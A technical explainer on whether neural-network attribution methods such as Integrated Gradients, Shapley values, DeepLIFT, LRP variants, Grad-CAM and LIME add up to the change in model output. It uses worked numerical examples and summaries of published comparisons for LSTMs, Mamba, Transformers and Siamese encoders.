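Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms uv′ and u′v cancel. Each factor contributes its own change times the average of the other factor's two values. In DeepLIFT's terms, the multiplier of u is (v + v′)/2.

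If u rises from 1 to 3 and v rises from 2 to 5, the product rises from 2 to 15, so Δ = 13. Here u contributes 2 × 3.5 = 7 and v contributes 3 × 2 = 6, which sum to 13. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the changes gives 2 × 5 = 10 and 3 × 3 = 9, which sum to 19, 6 more than Δ.

Changing only u adds 2 × 2 = 4, and changing only v adds 3 × 1 = 3. The remaining 2 × 3 = 6 arises only because both factors changed. The midpoint rule gives 3 of it to each factor, while the gradient rule gives the full 6 to each, and this double counting produces the extra 6.

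Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the same result as the midpoint rule. Along the straight line, the slope with respect to u is v, which rises steadily from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5, so Integrated Gradients gives u 2 × 3.5 = 7. For Shapley values, u contributes 2 × 2 = 4 if it switches first and 2 × 5 = 10 if it switches second, which also average to 7. The two methods also agree on x₁x₂x₃ with input (2, 3, 4) and a reference of zeros, where each feature gets 8.

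### Half to each factor, or everything to the signal

LRP has no reference, but two of its rules for products are special cases of the midpoint rule. If both factors are zero on the reference, each gets half the relevance, uv/2. If the gate has the same value on the reference as on the input, its change is zero and the signal gets all the relevance.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) compares these two rules with two others. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network reads a sequence step by step and stores information in memory cells, with gates that control what enters, stays and leaves. In the table, R is the product's relevance, g is the weighted sum that enters the gate's non-linear function, and s is the weighted sum that enters the signal's.

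| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives |
|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 0 | R |
| Equal halves | R/2 | R/2 |
| In proportion to the sums | R × g/(g + s) | R × s/(g + s) |
| In proportion to absolute values | R × \|g\|/(\|g\| + \|s\|) | R × \|s\|/(\|g\| + \|s\|) |

All four rules conserve relevance, but their explanations differed greatly in quality. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences from film reviews, deleted up to five words from each in order of their scores, and measured how the network's accuracy changed. The rule that gives all the relevance to the signal was among the best methods at finding the words that supported the correct class. The other three rules were almost no better than choosing words at random.

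They also trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers from a longer sequence. With the signal-takes-all rule, the scores correlated almost perfectly with the numbers. Gradient times input passed this test too, but the other three LRP rules did not.

Arras and colleagues justify the rule by looking for the nearest point where the product is zero. The gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the nearest such point has a signal of zero and an unchanged gate. Relative to that point, only the signal has changed. They also point out that Ancona and colleagues used ordinary gradients at the products in a comparison on LSTMs. Doing so breaks conservation, so Arras and colleagues consider the comparison's results for LRP inconclusive.

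For Mamba, equal halves worked better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rewrite the product as

y = ½uv + ½[uv],

where the brackets mark a value that the gradient calculation treats as constant. The output stays the same, but the gradient halves, which cancels the doubling. They also tried holding one whole factor constant, and it did worse in their tests.

The midpoint rule suggests a possible reason for the difference. Mamba's gates use SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z), which is 0 at z = 0, whereas an LSTM's sigmoid gates are ½ there. If the reference is z = 0 and a signal of 0, a Mamba gate and its signal each get half of the total. But if an LSTM gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its signal rises from 0 to 2, the signal gets 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 of the total of 1.8, and the gate gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

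*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* normalises the scores at matrix products with the same rescaling it uses at skip connections. Because each matrix's scores sum to R beforehand, the rescaling gives each matrix a total of R/2, the same as an equal split.

SiLU is a product in which both factors depend on the same value, so gradient times input doesn't conserve relevance either. At z = 2 the function returns 1.76, but the derivative times the input is 2.18. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the sigmoid factor as constant, which gives the correct 1.76. This has the same effect as LRP's usual treatment of non-linear functions.

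Mamba also has a recurrent part whose coefficients depend on the input, and they hold those constant too. With all these changes, the sum of the scores came much closer to the output in both a language model and an image model. They attribute the remaining gap to biases.

### The maximum

If a network merges two branches as max(u, v), with reference (0, 0) and input (3, 2), then Δ = 3. Since u is larger at the input, the gradient there is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the changes gives (3, 0). Shapley values also include what v would add without u, because they average each branch's contribution over both orders of switching from reference to input. If u switches first, it adds 3 and v adds nothing. If v switches first, it adds 2 and u adds the remaining 1. The averages are (2, 1).

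Both results are complete. In the Shapley result, the branches share the first two units of output equally because either branch could have produced them alone. The third unit goes to u because only u could have produced it. The same rule applies to more than two branches if they all start from zero. With values of 3, 2 and 1, all three branches share the first unit, the two larger ones share the second, and the largest gets the third. Sorting the branch values is enough to find the Shapley values, without going through all subsets.

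The gradient rule adds up here only because v is not ahead of u on the reference. With a reference of (0, 1), v starts out ahead:

| Method | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output change Δ | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times change | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The output is already 1 at the second reference, so the gradient rule credits u with one unit too many. Integrated Gradients credits v until u exceeds it halfway along the line.

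DeepLIFT can treat the maximum as v + ReLU(u − v). With reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule then gives u and v attributions of (3, 0) and RevealCancel gives (2, 1), so the choice between the rules is the same as for the minimum.

LRP avoids the problem of the changing winner because it divides the output rather than the change. Sending all relevance to the larger branch always conserves the total. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes LRP as a game between two players who trace routes back through the network. It uses this rule for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations.

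### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of numbers, called logits, into positive weights that sum to 1:

sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N)).

Raising one logit in a softmax raises its own weight and lowers all the others. The Rescale rule for a function like ReLU can't represent the effect on the other weights, because it pairs each output with a single input. If the rule is applied to softmax position by position, it uses the multiplier Δsᵢ/Δxᵢ and attributes each weight's entire change to the logit at the same position.

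If the logits rise from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the second softmax weight falls from 0.5 to 0.269. If that weight is the output, Δ = −0.231.

| Method | First logit | Second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale, position by position | 0 | −0.231 | −0.231 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.462 | 0.231 | −0.231 |
| Shapley values | −0.421 | 0.190 | −0.231 |

All three methods give the right sum, but Rescale's explanation is backwards. It gives the first logit no attribution, even though the second weight fell because the first logit rose more than the second. The second logit's rise alone would have raised the second weight.

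Even the total is preserved only if every logit changes. If the logits go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the second weight falls from 0.5 to 0.119 while its logit stays the same. No multiplier can turn a change of zero into −0.381, so that contribution is missing from the total. Software that registers softmax as an ordinary element-wise activation has both problems.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive an LRP rule for softmax from its linear approximation at the input. If Rⱼ is the relevance of the weight sⱼ, logit i receives

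xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ).

The subtraction represents the competition between positions. In the example, the first weight has no relevance and the second has 0.269. The first logit receives −0.393 and the second 0.197. These signs are right, but the scores sum to −0.197 instead of 0.269.

The rule assigns the missing 0.466 to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues argue that softmax needs one because it returns 1/N at each of its N positions when all logits are zero. Here that default output is 0.5, and the rest of the bias is the error of the linear approximation. They count relevance assigned to a bias as preserved, since one can treat the bias as an extra neuron. Under the definition of completeness, that relevance is still missing because no input feature receives it.

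### Attention and layer normalisation in Transformers

A Transformer's attention layers combine softmax with two products. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of which are vectors. It multiplies one token's query by every token's key to get logits, and softmax turns these into attention weights. The layer's output for that token is the sum of all values times their weights. If Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, the calculation is

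A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the difference between the total and the sum of gradient times input attributions in an attention layer. If the logits and token vectors are centred around zero, the difference depends on twice the covariance between them. The factor of two arises because each logit is a product of two token vectors. The covariance is rarely zero because the layer computes the logits from those same vectors.

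Layer normalisation causes an even larger loss. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant ε added to the variance for stability. Ali and colleagues prove that gradient times input passes back only the fraction

1 − Var/(Var + ε) = ε/(Var + ε)

of the relevance. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000. Doubling all the activations barely changes the normalised result, so moving along the line from zero to the activations has almost no effect on the output.

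Their fix, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights and the standard deviation constant during the backward pass. This makes both layers linear, so the basic LRP rule conserves relevance through them, apart from biases. A programmer can implement this by marking these quantities as constants and running ordinary gradient times input. But queries and keys get no relevance, so the explanation omits why the model attended to one token rather than another.

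AttnLRP instead splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors and uses the softmax rule above. To see the difference, suppose two tokens have values of 4 and 8 and logits of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0. Their attention weights are then ¾ and ¼, so the output is 3 + 2 = 5.

| Rule | First value | Second value | First logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 2.09 |
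| Midpoint rule, with zero values and equal logits as reference | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 5 |

With equal weights the output would have been 6, so attending more to the smaller value lowered it. AttnLRP and the midpoint rule both reflect this by giving the first logit a negative score. CP-LRP does not, but its scores account for the whole output. The midpoint rule's scores also account for the whole output, but the rule needs a reference.

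Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP avoids the non-linear steps instead of explaining them. They also say that many stricter rules for softmax are numerically unstable. *Playing the Network Backward* nevertheless follows CP-LRP in holding the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant. Using the full gradient through the attention block reduced the method's score for locating objects from 0.711 to 0.624.

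*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early implementations of LRP for Transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks. They had no rule for the activation functions in the other layers, and plain gradients through a function such as SiLU can also change the total.

### HiLRP and the missing relevance

Many newer image models reduce the resolution in stages by merging neighbouring patches, and LRP had no rules for these steps. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, from September 2026, sort the operations of such models into four types:

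- Linear maps, including the merging of patches, divide relevance in proportion to the weighted inputs, with extra weight for positive ones.
- Products of two branches hold one factor constant, so all relevance goes to the other.
- Normalisations and gates hold the divisor or the gate constant.
- Operations that only rearrange values copy the relevance to its original position.

If every step conserves the total, the whole network does too, so a new model needs a new proof only if it contains a fifth type of operation.

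Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with AttnLRP, which they extended to these models without adding rules for the new operations. They measured the sum of the pixel scores as a share of the model's output, where 1 means the scores add up exactly. They also measured how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object, a test called the pointing game.

| Model | AttnLRP: sum | AttnLRP: pointing | HiLRP: sum | HiLRP: pointing |
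|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

Scores that sum to zero can still have their highest point on the object, so the pointing game doesn't detect the loss. A normalisation layer without its own rule is enough to cause the loss. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a check that stops the calculation if any such layer runs without a rule.

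HiLRP's own sums are also far from 1. On EfficientViT-B1, 87% of the output is missing from the pixel scores. Nishankar and colleagues claim exact conservation only between tokens, and trace the loss to the rule they use in convolutional layers and where the model turns pixels into tokens. That rule reduces noise in the maps.

They also compared the two ways of handling attention. AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance and CP-LRP's rule kept 0.82, so they use CP-LRP's. On an ordinary vision Transformer, AttnLRP's rule located objects better but more than doubled the conservation error.

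### Comparing the rules with leave-one-out scores

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests both attention rules against leave-one-out scores. A feature's leave-one-out score is the drop in the output after removing that feature alone. Computing these scores takes one run of the model per feature, so a method that approximates them in a single backward pass would save a lot of computation.

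Their paper first shows that splitting each product equally gives scores that depend on the order of multiplication. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ gets half and the others get a quarter each, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are (12, 6, 6). Both sets sum to 24, but Shapley values for the whole function give each input 8. Applying the midpoint rule at each step with a reference of zeros gives the same uneven scores, so the result can depend on order even when the rule is exact for each product.

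To test this in a trained model, they built two small networks for handwritten digits, with attention but no softmax. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, one as (QKᵀ)V and the other as Q(KᵀV). AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated Gradients gave both networks identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores.

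The main experiment used BERT, a 12-layer language model, on two collections of film reviews: SST, which has short sentences, and IMDB, which has longer texts. You and colleagues removed one token at a time by masking it from the attention layers and measured the change in the output. In a second test, they removed tokens cumulatively, once from the least relevant up and once from the most relevant down. The removal score in the table is the difference between these two results, and a higher score is better.

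| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal score, SST | Removal score, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights across layers and ignores the values. On SST, CP-LRP had a much higher correlation than AttnLRP but a slightly worse removal score. On IMDB, their correlations were practically equal.

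You et al. then replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's, one layer at a time. On SST this helped most around layers 6 and 10. They suspect the linear approximation of softmax is the problem, especially when logits are large but similar. Attention is then spread almost evenly, and its local slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole token.

The results support holding attention constant in BERT on short sentences, but they don't establish that CP-LRP divides the output more accurately. Leave-one-out scores don't themselves add up to the change in output. In the product x₁x₂x₃, removing any factor reduces the output from 24 to zero, so each factor gets 24 and the total is 72. In the attention example with values of 4 and 8, masking the first token raises the output from 5 to 8, so its leave-one-out score is −3, while CP-LRP gives it +3. Masking also produces inputs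 unlike those the model saw in training, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

Their calculation may have affected some of the correlations too. They divide each set of scores by its sum, and dividing by a negative sum reverses every sign. This could matter for Integrated Gradients, whose scores have a negative sum whenever the output is lower than the reference output.

### Two inputs joined by a dot product

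A Siamese encoder processes two inputs with the same network and compares the results. Search engines use such models to match queries with documents. The network turns each text into a vector, called its embedding, and the similarity of texts a and b is the dot product of their embeddings, f(a, b) = e(a)·e(b).

The midpoint rule can divide this similarity among the words of both texts, but it doesn't show which word in one text matched which word in the other. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that this is why similarity models need scores for pairs of features.

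Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extend Integrated Gradients to pairs. They average the encoder's derivatives along a straight line from a reference to each text, and combine the two sets of averages into a score for every pair of features. If r is the reference text, the pair scores sum to

f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r).

For a product of two numbers, this is the part of the change that arises only because both factors changed. In the earlier example, it is 15 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 6, which the midpoint rule split equally between u and v. If the reference has a similarity of zero with every text, the last three terms are zero and the pair scores sum to f(a, b). Adding up the feature scores for each pair of tokens then gives one score per pair, without changing the total.

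Ordinary encoders have no such reference. Möller and colleagues create one by subtracting the embedding of a text made only of padding tokens from all embeddings, so the padding text's embedding becomes zero. Most encoders compare texts by cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both embeddings. This is undefined for a zero vector, so the researchers use the plain dot product.

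These changes alter the similarities, so the researchers have to train the model further before they can explain it. The best model's correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 on a scale up to 100. Opitz and colleagues note that an approximate version works on unmodified models, and that BiLRP, a variant of LRP, also produces scores for pairs.

In practice, how close the sum comes to the change in output depends on the number of integration steps. For token representations in layer 9 of that model, 50 steps reduced the average error to 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and in earlier layers the error hadn't started to converge after 2,500. In another model of the same depth, 2,500 steps reduced the error for the input layer to about 0.01.

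In one example, the pair scores linked "not … good" in one sentence to "bad" in the other. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the top 5% of token pairs summed to 77% of the similarity on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Large positive and negative scores often cancel, so the sum of the few strongest matches can be far from the total. To bring the standard deviation below 5 points, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78% of the token pairs.

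Some search models use a maximum instead of one dot product for the whole text. ColBERT, which Opitz and colleagues describe, finds the best-matching document token for each query token. The similarity is exactly the sum of these pairs' scores. But each token's embedding contains information from the surrounding words, so a match between two embeddings is not necessarily a match between the two words.

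HiLRP takes a simpler approach to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions. It keeps the caption fixed and attributes the similarity only to the picture. Cosine similarity doesn't change when an embedding gets longer, so gradient times input would give the embedding attributions that sum to zero, as it does for a normalisation layer without ε. Nishankar and colleagues prevent this by holding the embeddings' lengths constant.

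## Which attribution methods do not add up, and why?

Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and DeepLIFT add up because they account for the whole change from the reference to the input. Many popular methods use less information. Some use only the slope of the output at the input, some test one feature at a time, and others discard part of the signal as it passes back through the network.

### Slopes are not changes

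The simplest gradient method uses the partial derivatives as scores, which generally don't add up to the change in the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments as 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But for someone who put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second only 10,000. The derivatives sum to 11.05, which isn't an amount of money.

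Gradient times input fixes the units, but it assumes that the slope at the input held all the way from zero. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1. The curve is almost flat at x = 1, so gradient times input gives only 0.034. For x², which gets steeper, it gives 8 at x = 2, although the output has risen by only 4. In example A, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the slope at (1, 1) is zero, so the attributions total zero.

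A method that uses only the model's behaviour near the input cannot always produce scores that add up to Δ. Near (1, 1), example A has the same output and gradient as a model that returns 1 for every input, so a purely local method must give both models the same scores. With the reference (0, 0), however, Δ is 1 for example A and 0 for the constant model.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves a broader result for models made of linear pieces. If the scores depend only on the piece that contains the input, you generally can't recover the output from them. With n input features, each piece has n slopes and a constant, and n scores can't determine n + 1 numbers.

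Complete methods therefore have to depend on what the model does away from the input. In an example from the same paper, the slopes are (1, 3) while both features are at most 1, and (3, 1) once both exceed 1. With the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4), though the slopes at both points are the same. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but it is less so given that most of the path from the reference to (1.5, 1.5) lies where x₂ has the larger slope.

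SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Sarpong and Commey show that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so it is still a slope. In example A, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves some copies back into the region where the output rises. Multiplying the average gradient by the input then gives each feature about 0.08, for a total of 0.16 instead of 1. Many implementations also average absolute values, which removes the signs. Smoothing doesn't change the gradient of a linear model, because the slope is the same everywhere.

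### Euler's theorem and networks without biases

Gradient times input is exact for one important class of non-linear models. Suppose that multiplying every feature by a positive number c multiplies the output by c as well:

f(cx₁, …, cxₙ) = c × f(x₁, …, xₙ).

Such a function is homogeneous of degree 1. Differentiate both sides with respect to c. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum of xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features, with the derivatives taken at the point cx. The right side becomes f(x). Setting c = 1 gives

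x₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ ∂f/∂xₙ = f(x).

If multiplying the input by c multiplies the output by c, the gradient times input scores sum to f(x), by Euler's theorem. If the output is multiplied by cᵏ instead, the scores sum to k × f(x). The total is therefore twice the output when a model multiplies two branches that each scale by c.

A network of linear layers and ReLUs without biases meets the condition. Multiplying the input of a linear layer by a positive c multiplies its output by c. The same is true of a ReLU, since max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z), and therefore of a chain of these layers. The network's output at an input of zeros is 0, so f(x) is also the change in output from a reference of zeros. Example B, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has no biases, and its scores of (1, 0) at (1, 2) sum to the correct total of 1. The theorem only requires that the gradient exist at the input.

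In these networks, Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros gives the same scores as gradient times input. Scaling the input down toward zero doesn't change the gradient, so the average gradient along that path equals the gradient at the input.

Most real networks have biases. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, tested how much this matters in several image classifiers. They multiplied a layer's activations by their gradients and summed the products, using the scores of 20 randomly chosen classes and every image in ImageNet's validation set. At most layers, the sums correlated almost perfectly with the class scores. The correlation was far lower at the pixels and in very early layers, and batch normalisation also disturbed it. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish completeness, because constant offsets and differences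 in scale don't affect it.

### Full gradients: giving the biases a share

Srinivas and Fleuret restore the total by scoring the biases too. Multiplying the features and all the biases by c multiplies every layer's output by c, so the network is homogeneous in features and biases together. Euler's theorem then gives

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The full gradients are the input gradients together with the bias terms. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checks the identity numerically and finds only rounding error, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

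Example A has two biases. Written as a − ReLU(b − x₁ − x₂) with a = b = 1, it has these terms:

| | x₁ | x₂ | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reference (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row sums to the output at that point, so the differences sum to Δ. But the whole change goes to b, the threshold at which the output stops rising, and none to the features. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to attributions that depend on the choice of reference. It doesn't satisfy completeness as defined for features, though, and it doesn't show which feature raised the output.

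For activation functions other than ReLU, Srinivas and Fleuret add an implicit bias, the part of the function's output that slope times input leaves out. A sigmoid with an input of 0 has an implicit bias of ½, its entire output. The running averages in batch normalisation layers also count as biases, and they found that these were often much larger than the ordinary ones. Implicit biases extend the identity to networks with other activation functions, but only because they are defined as whatever is missing.

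FullGrad explains an image by combining the full gradients into one map. It takes their absolute values, rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, enlarges them to the size of the image, and adds them up. The resulting map no longer sums to the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also points out that the map omits the biases of fully connected layers. FullGrad nevertheless beat Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM at finding pixels whose removal barely changes the output. But signs mattered in a test that turned handwritten 8s into 3s by erasing pixels, and there a version that kept the signs did better than the one that took absolute values.

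### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out scores, also called removal scores, don't add up either. Removing a feature here means setting it to its reference value. In example A, both scores are 0 because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. In example B, removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both scores are 1 and the total is 2. The correct total is 1 in both examples.

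For two features, the completeness gap of these removal scores is

f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂′) − f(x₁′, x₂) + f(x₁′, x₂′).

This is the joint effect of the two features, the part of Δ that remains after subtracting what each feature does alone. In example A it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The features are redundant, so removing either one leaves the output unchanged. In example B it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Both features are necessary, so each one gets credit for all of Δ.

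The same idea works for any number of features. Let v(S) be the change in output from switching the features in S from their reference values to their input values. The effect of a single feature is the change it causes alone. The effect of a larger group is the change from switching the whole group, minus the effects of all smaller groups inside it. If c_T is the effect of group T, v(S) is the sum of c_T over all groups T inside S, including S itself. Removing a feature cancels every effect that involves it, so the removal scores together count c_T once for each member of T. They added up to three times the output for the product x₁x₂x₃ because its only effect belongs to all three features together.

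| Method | What each member of a group gets from a joint effect c_T | Total, example A | Total, example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the reference | Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Removing one feature from the input | All of c_T | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values | c_T divided by the size of the group | 1 | 1 |

Ancona and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of paths. A removal score is the integral of the slope along a line where only one feature changes and the others stay at their input values. Each feature has its own line, and the lines don't form a single path from the reference to the input.

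Removal scores can still work better for finding the few features with the largest individual effects. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from one image of a handwritten zero in order of their scores. The output initially changed faster with removal scores, but after about 20 pixels, the set chosen by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect.

LIME is a compromise between testing single features and testing all combinations. It removes random sets of features, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to samples closer to the input. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. This model doesn't have to match the real one at the input or the reference, so the coefficients don't have to sum to Δ.

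If LIME uses all four combinations in the two examples and halves the weight with each removed feature, the coefficients are ⅓ each in example A and ⅔ each in example B, with totals of ⅔ and 1⅓. The more the weights favour the input, the closer these totals get to the removal totals of 0 and 2. LIME also often includes a penalty that shrinks coefficients or sets some to zero, which can change the sum.

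The fit is exact if the features have no joint effects and there is no penalty. For other models, the weights have to change. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, gives infinite weight to the input and the reference, which forces the fitted model through both points. Its weights for all other combinations make the coefficients equal to the Shapley values.

### Adding up for every subset

Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the attributions in the set sum to the drop in output when all n return to their reference values. Removal scores satisfy sensitivity-1, because each score is the drop in output when one feature is removed. In a model with N features, sensitivity-N is completeness.

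In example A, sensitivity-1 requires scores of (0, 0), while sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 1, so no attributions can satisfy both. In general, satisfying sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2 means that every pair of features has a joint effect of zero. If this holds for all inputs, the effect of changing one feature never depends on another, and the model must have the form

f(x) = constant + h₁(x₁) + … + h_N(x_N).

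Ancona and colleagues state that the methods they compare satisfy sensitivity-n for all n only if the model is linear. But their proof rules out only joint effects between inputs, so the model can still be a sum of curved functions hᵢ, each of a single input. For the model x₁² + x₂² with a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and removal scores all give (x₁², x₂²). For every subset of inputs, these scores add up to the change in output when that subset is set to zero. Gradient times input fails this test because it doubles both scores.

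Since few real models have this form, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to adding up. For each subset size, they drew 100 random subsets of features and correlated the sum of the attributions with the drop in output when those features were removed. Removal scores did best for very small subsets and got steadily worse as the subsets grew. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT better captured the combined effect of many features. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlations were close to 1 for almost every size, which suggests that each word contributed almost independently.

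Kůr and colleagues (2026) identify a more practical case in which the simple methods become exact. Their framework explains predictions using concepts, such as textures or parts of objects, instead of input features. An encoder turns the activations of one layer into concept values, a decoder reconstructs the activations from them, and the rest of the network computes the output. If the decoder and the rest of the network together are affine, meaning linear plus a constant, adding a concept, removing it, and gradient times input all give a concept the same score. The scores sum exactly to the reconstructed output minus the output with all concepts at zero.

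If that part of the model is curved, the three rules can disagree, but the curvature limits the error. Let v be the vector of concept values, and let M be a number such that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. The root mean square of the completeness gap is then at most

M × √(average of ‖v‖⁴).

The bound requires a gradient without jumps, so it doesn't generally cover ReLU layers between the concepts and the output. Kůr and colleagues tested five kinds of encoder and decoder on the last layers of a ResNet-50. With the four affine decoders, the sums were exact apart from rounding. With the non-linear decoder, the error stayed below their bound, but the bound was 100 to 1,000 times too large to be informative.

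The scores also add up exactly to the reconstructed model's output, which can differ from the original model's output if the reconstruction loses information.

### Changing or discarding part of the signal

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever they reach a ReLU on the backward pass. In example B's network, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the smaller feature determines the output. At (2, 1) that feature is x₂, so the gradient is (0, 1). The value that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass is −1. Guided backpropagation sets this to zero and gives (1, 0), which assigns all the credit to x₁, the feature with no local effect. Multiplying by the input gives a total of 2, twice the output.

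Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the extra step in guided backpropagation makes the backward pass non-linear. The scores from separate routes therefore no longer add up to the score of the whole. If no negative value ever reaches a ReLU, guided backpropagation is the same as the ordinary gradient, and multiplying it by the input gives scores that add up exactly to the output in networks without biases.

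Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late convolutional layer, which has many channels, each with one value per image position. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions, adds up the channels using these averages as weights, and sets negative results to zero. Averaging loses the total whenever the gradient varies between positions. If the network ends by averaging each channel and applying one linear layer, each channel's gradient is the same at every position, and the map sums to the class score minus its bias before negative values are set to zero. For example, positions with values of 3 and −1 sum to 2, but the finished map contains 3 and 0, which sum to 3. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies gradients and activations position by position, which preserves the total whenever gradient times input does so for the part of the network after that layer.

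Raw attention weights do not add up to the model's output, because for each token they sum to 1 whatever that output is. Multiplying the weights by the values, as CP-LRP does, gives scores that sum to the layer's output. The same holds for the model's output if everything after the layer is linear and has no biases.

### Scores that only rank

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks the internal components of a language model, such as attention heads, by how much a behaviour depends on them, without requiring their scores to add up to a total. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and uses the current scores to keep about k components active. It replaces the activations of the other components with activations from a different prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original behaviour.

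The method gives each component H a score s_H and keeps it active to the degree sigmoid(s_H + c), choosing c so that these degrees sum to k. Adding 100 to every score lowers c by 100 and changes nothing else, so scores of (2, 0, −2) and (102, 100, 98) are equivalent, and the sum of the scores has no meaning. If training starts at zero and uses plain gradient descent, the sum stays at exactly 0. After one step, the expected scores are approximately a weighted form of Integrated Gradients minus its average over all components, and subtracting that average makes them sum to zero.

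The method still took first place on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, which only requires ranking them. Its average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

### What the scores sum to

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey includes a matrix of methods and the conditions they satisfy. The matrix correctly lists SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and removal scores as incomplete in general. It lists gradient times input as conditionally complete, but the survey's text gives the condition as linearity, which example B contradicts.

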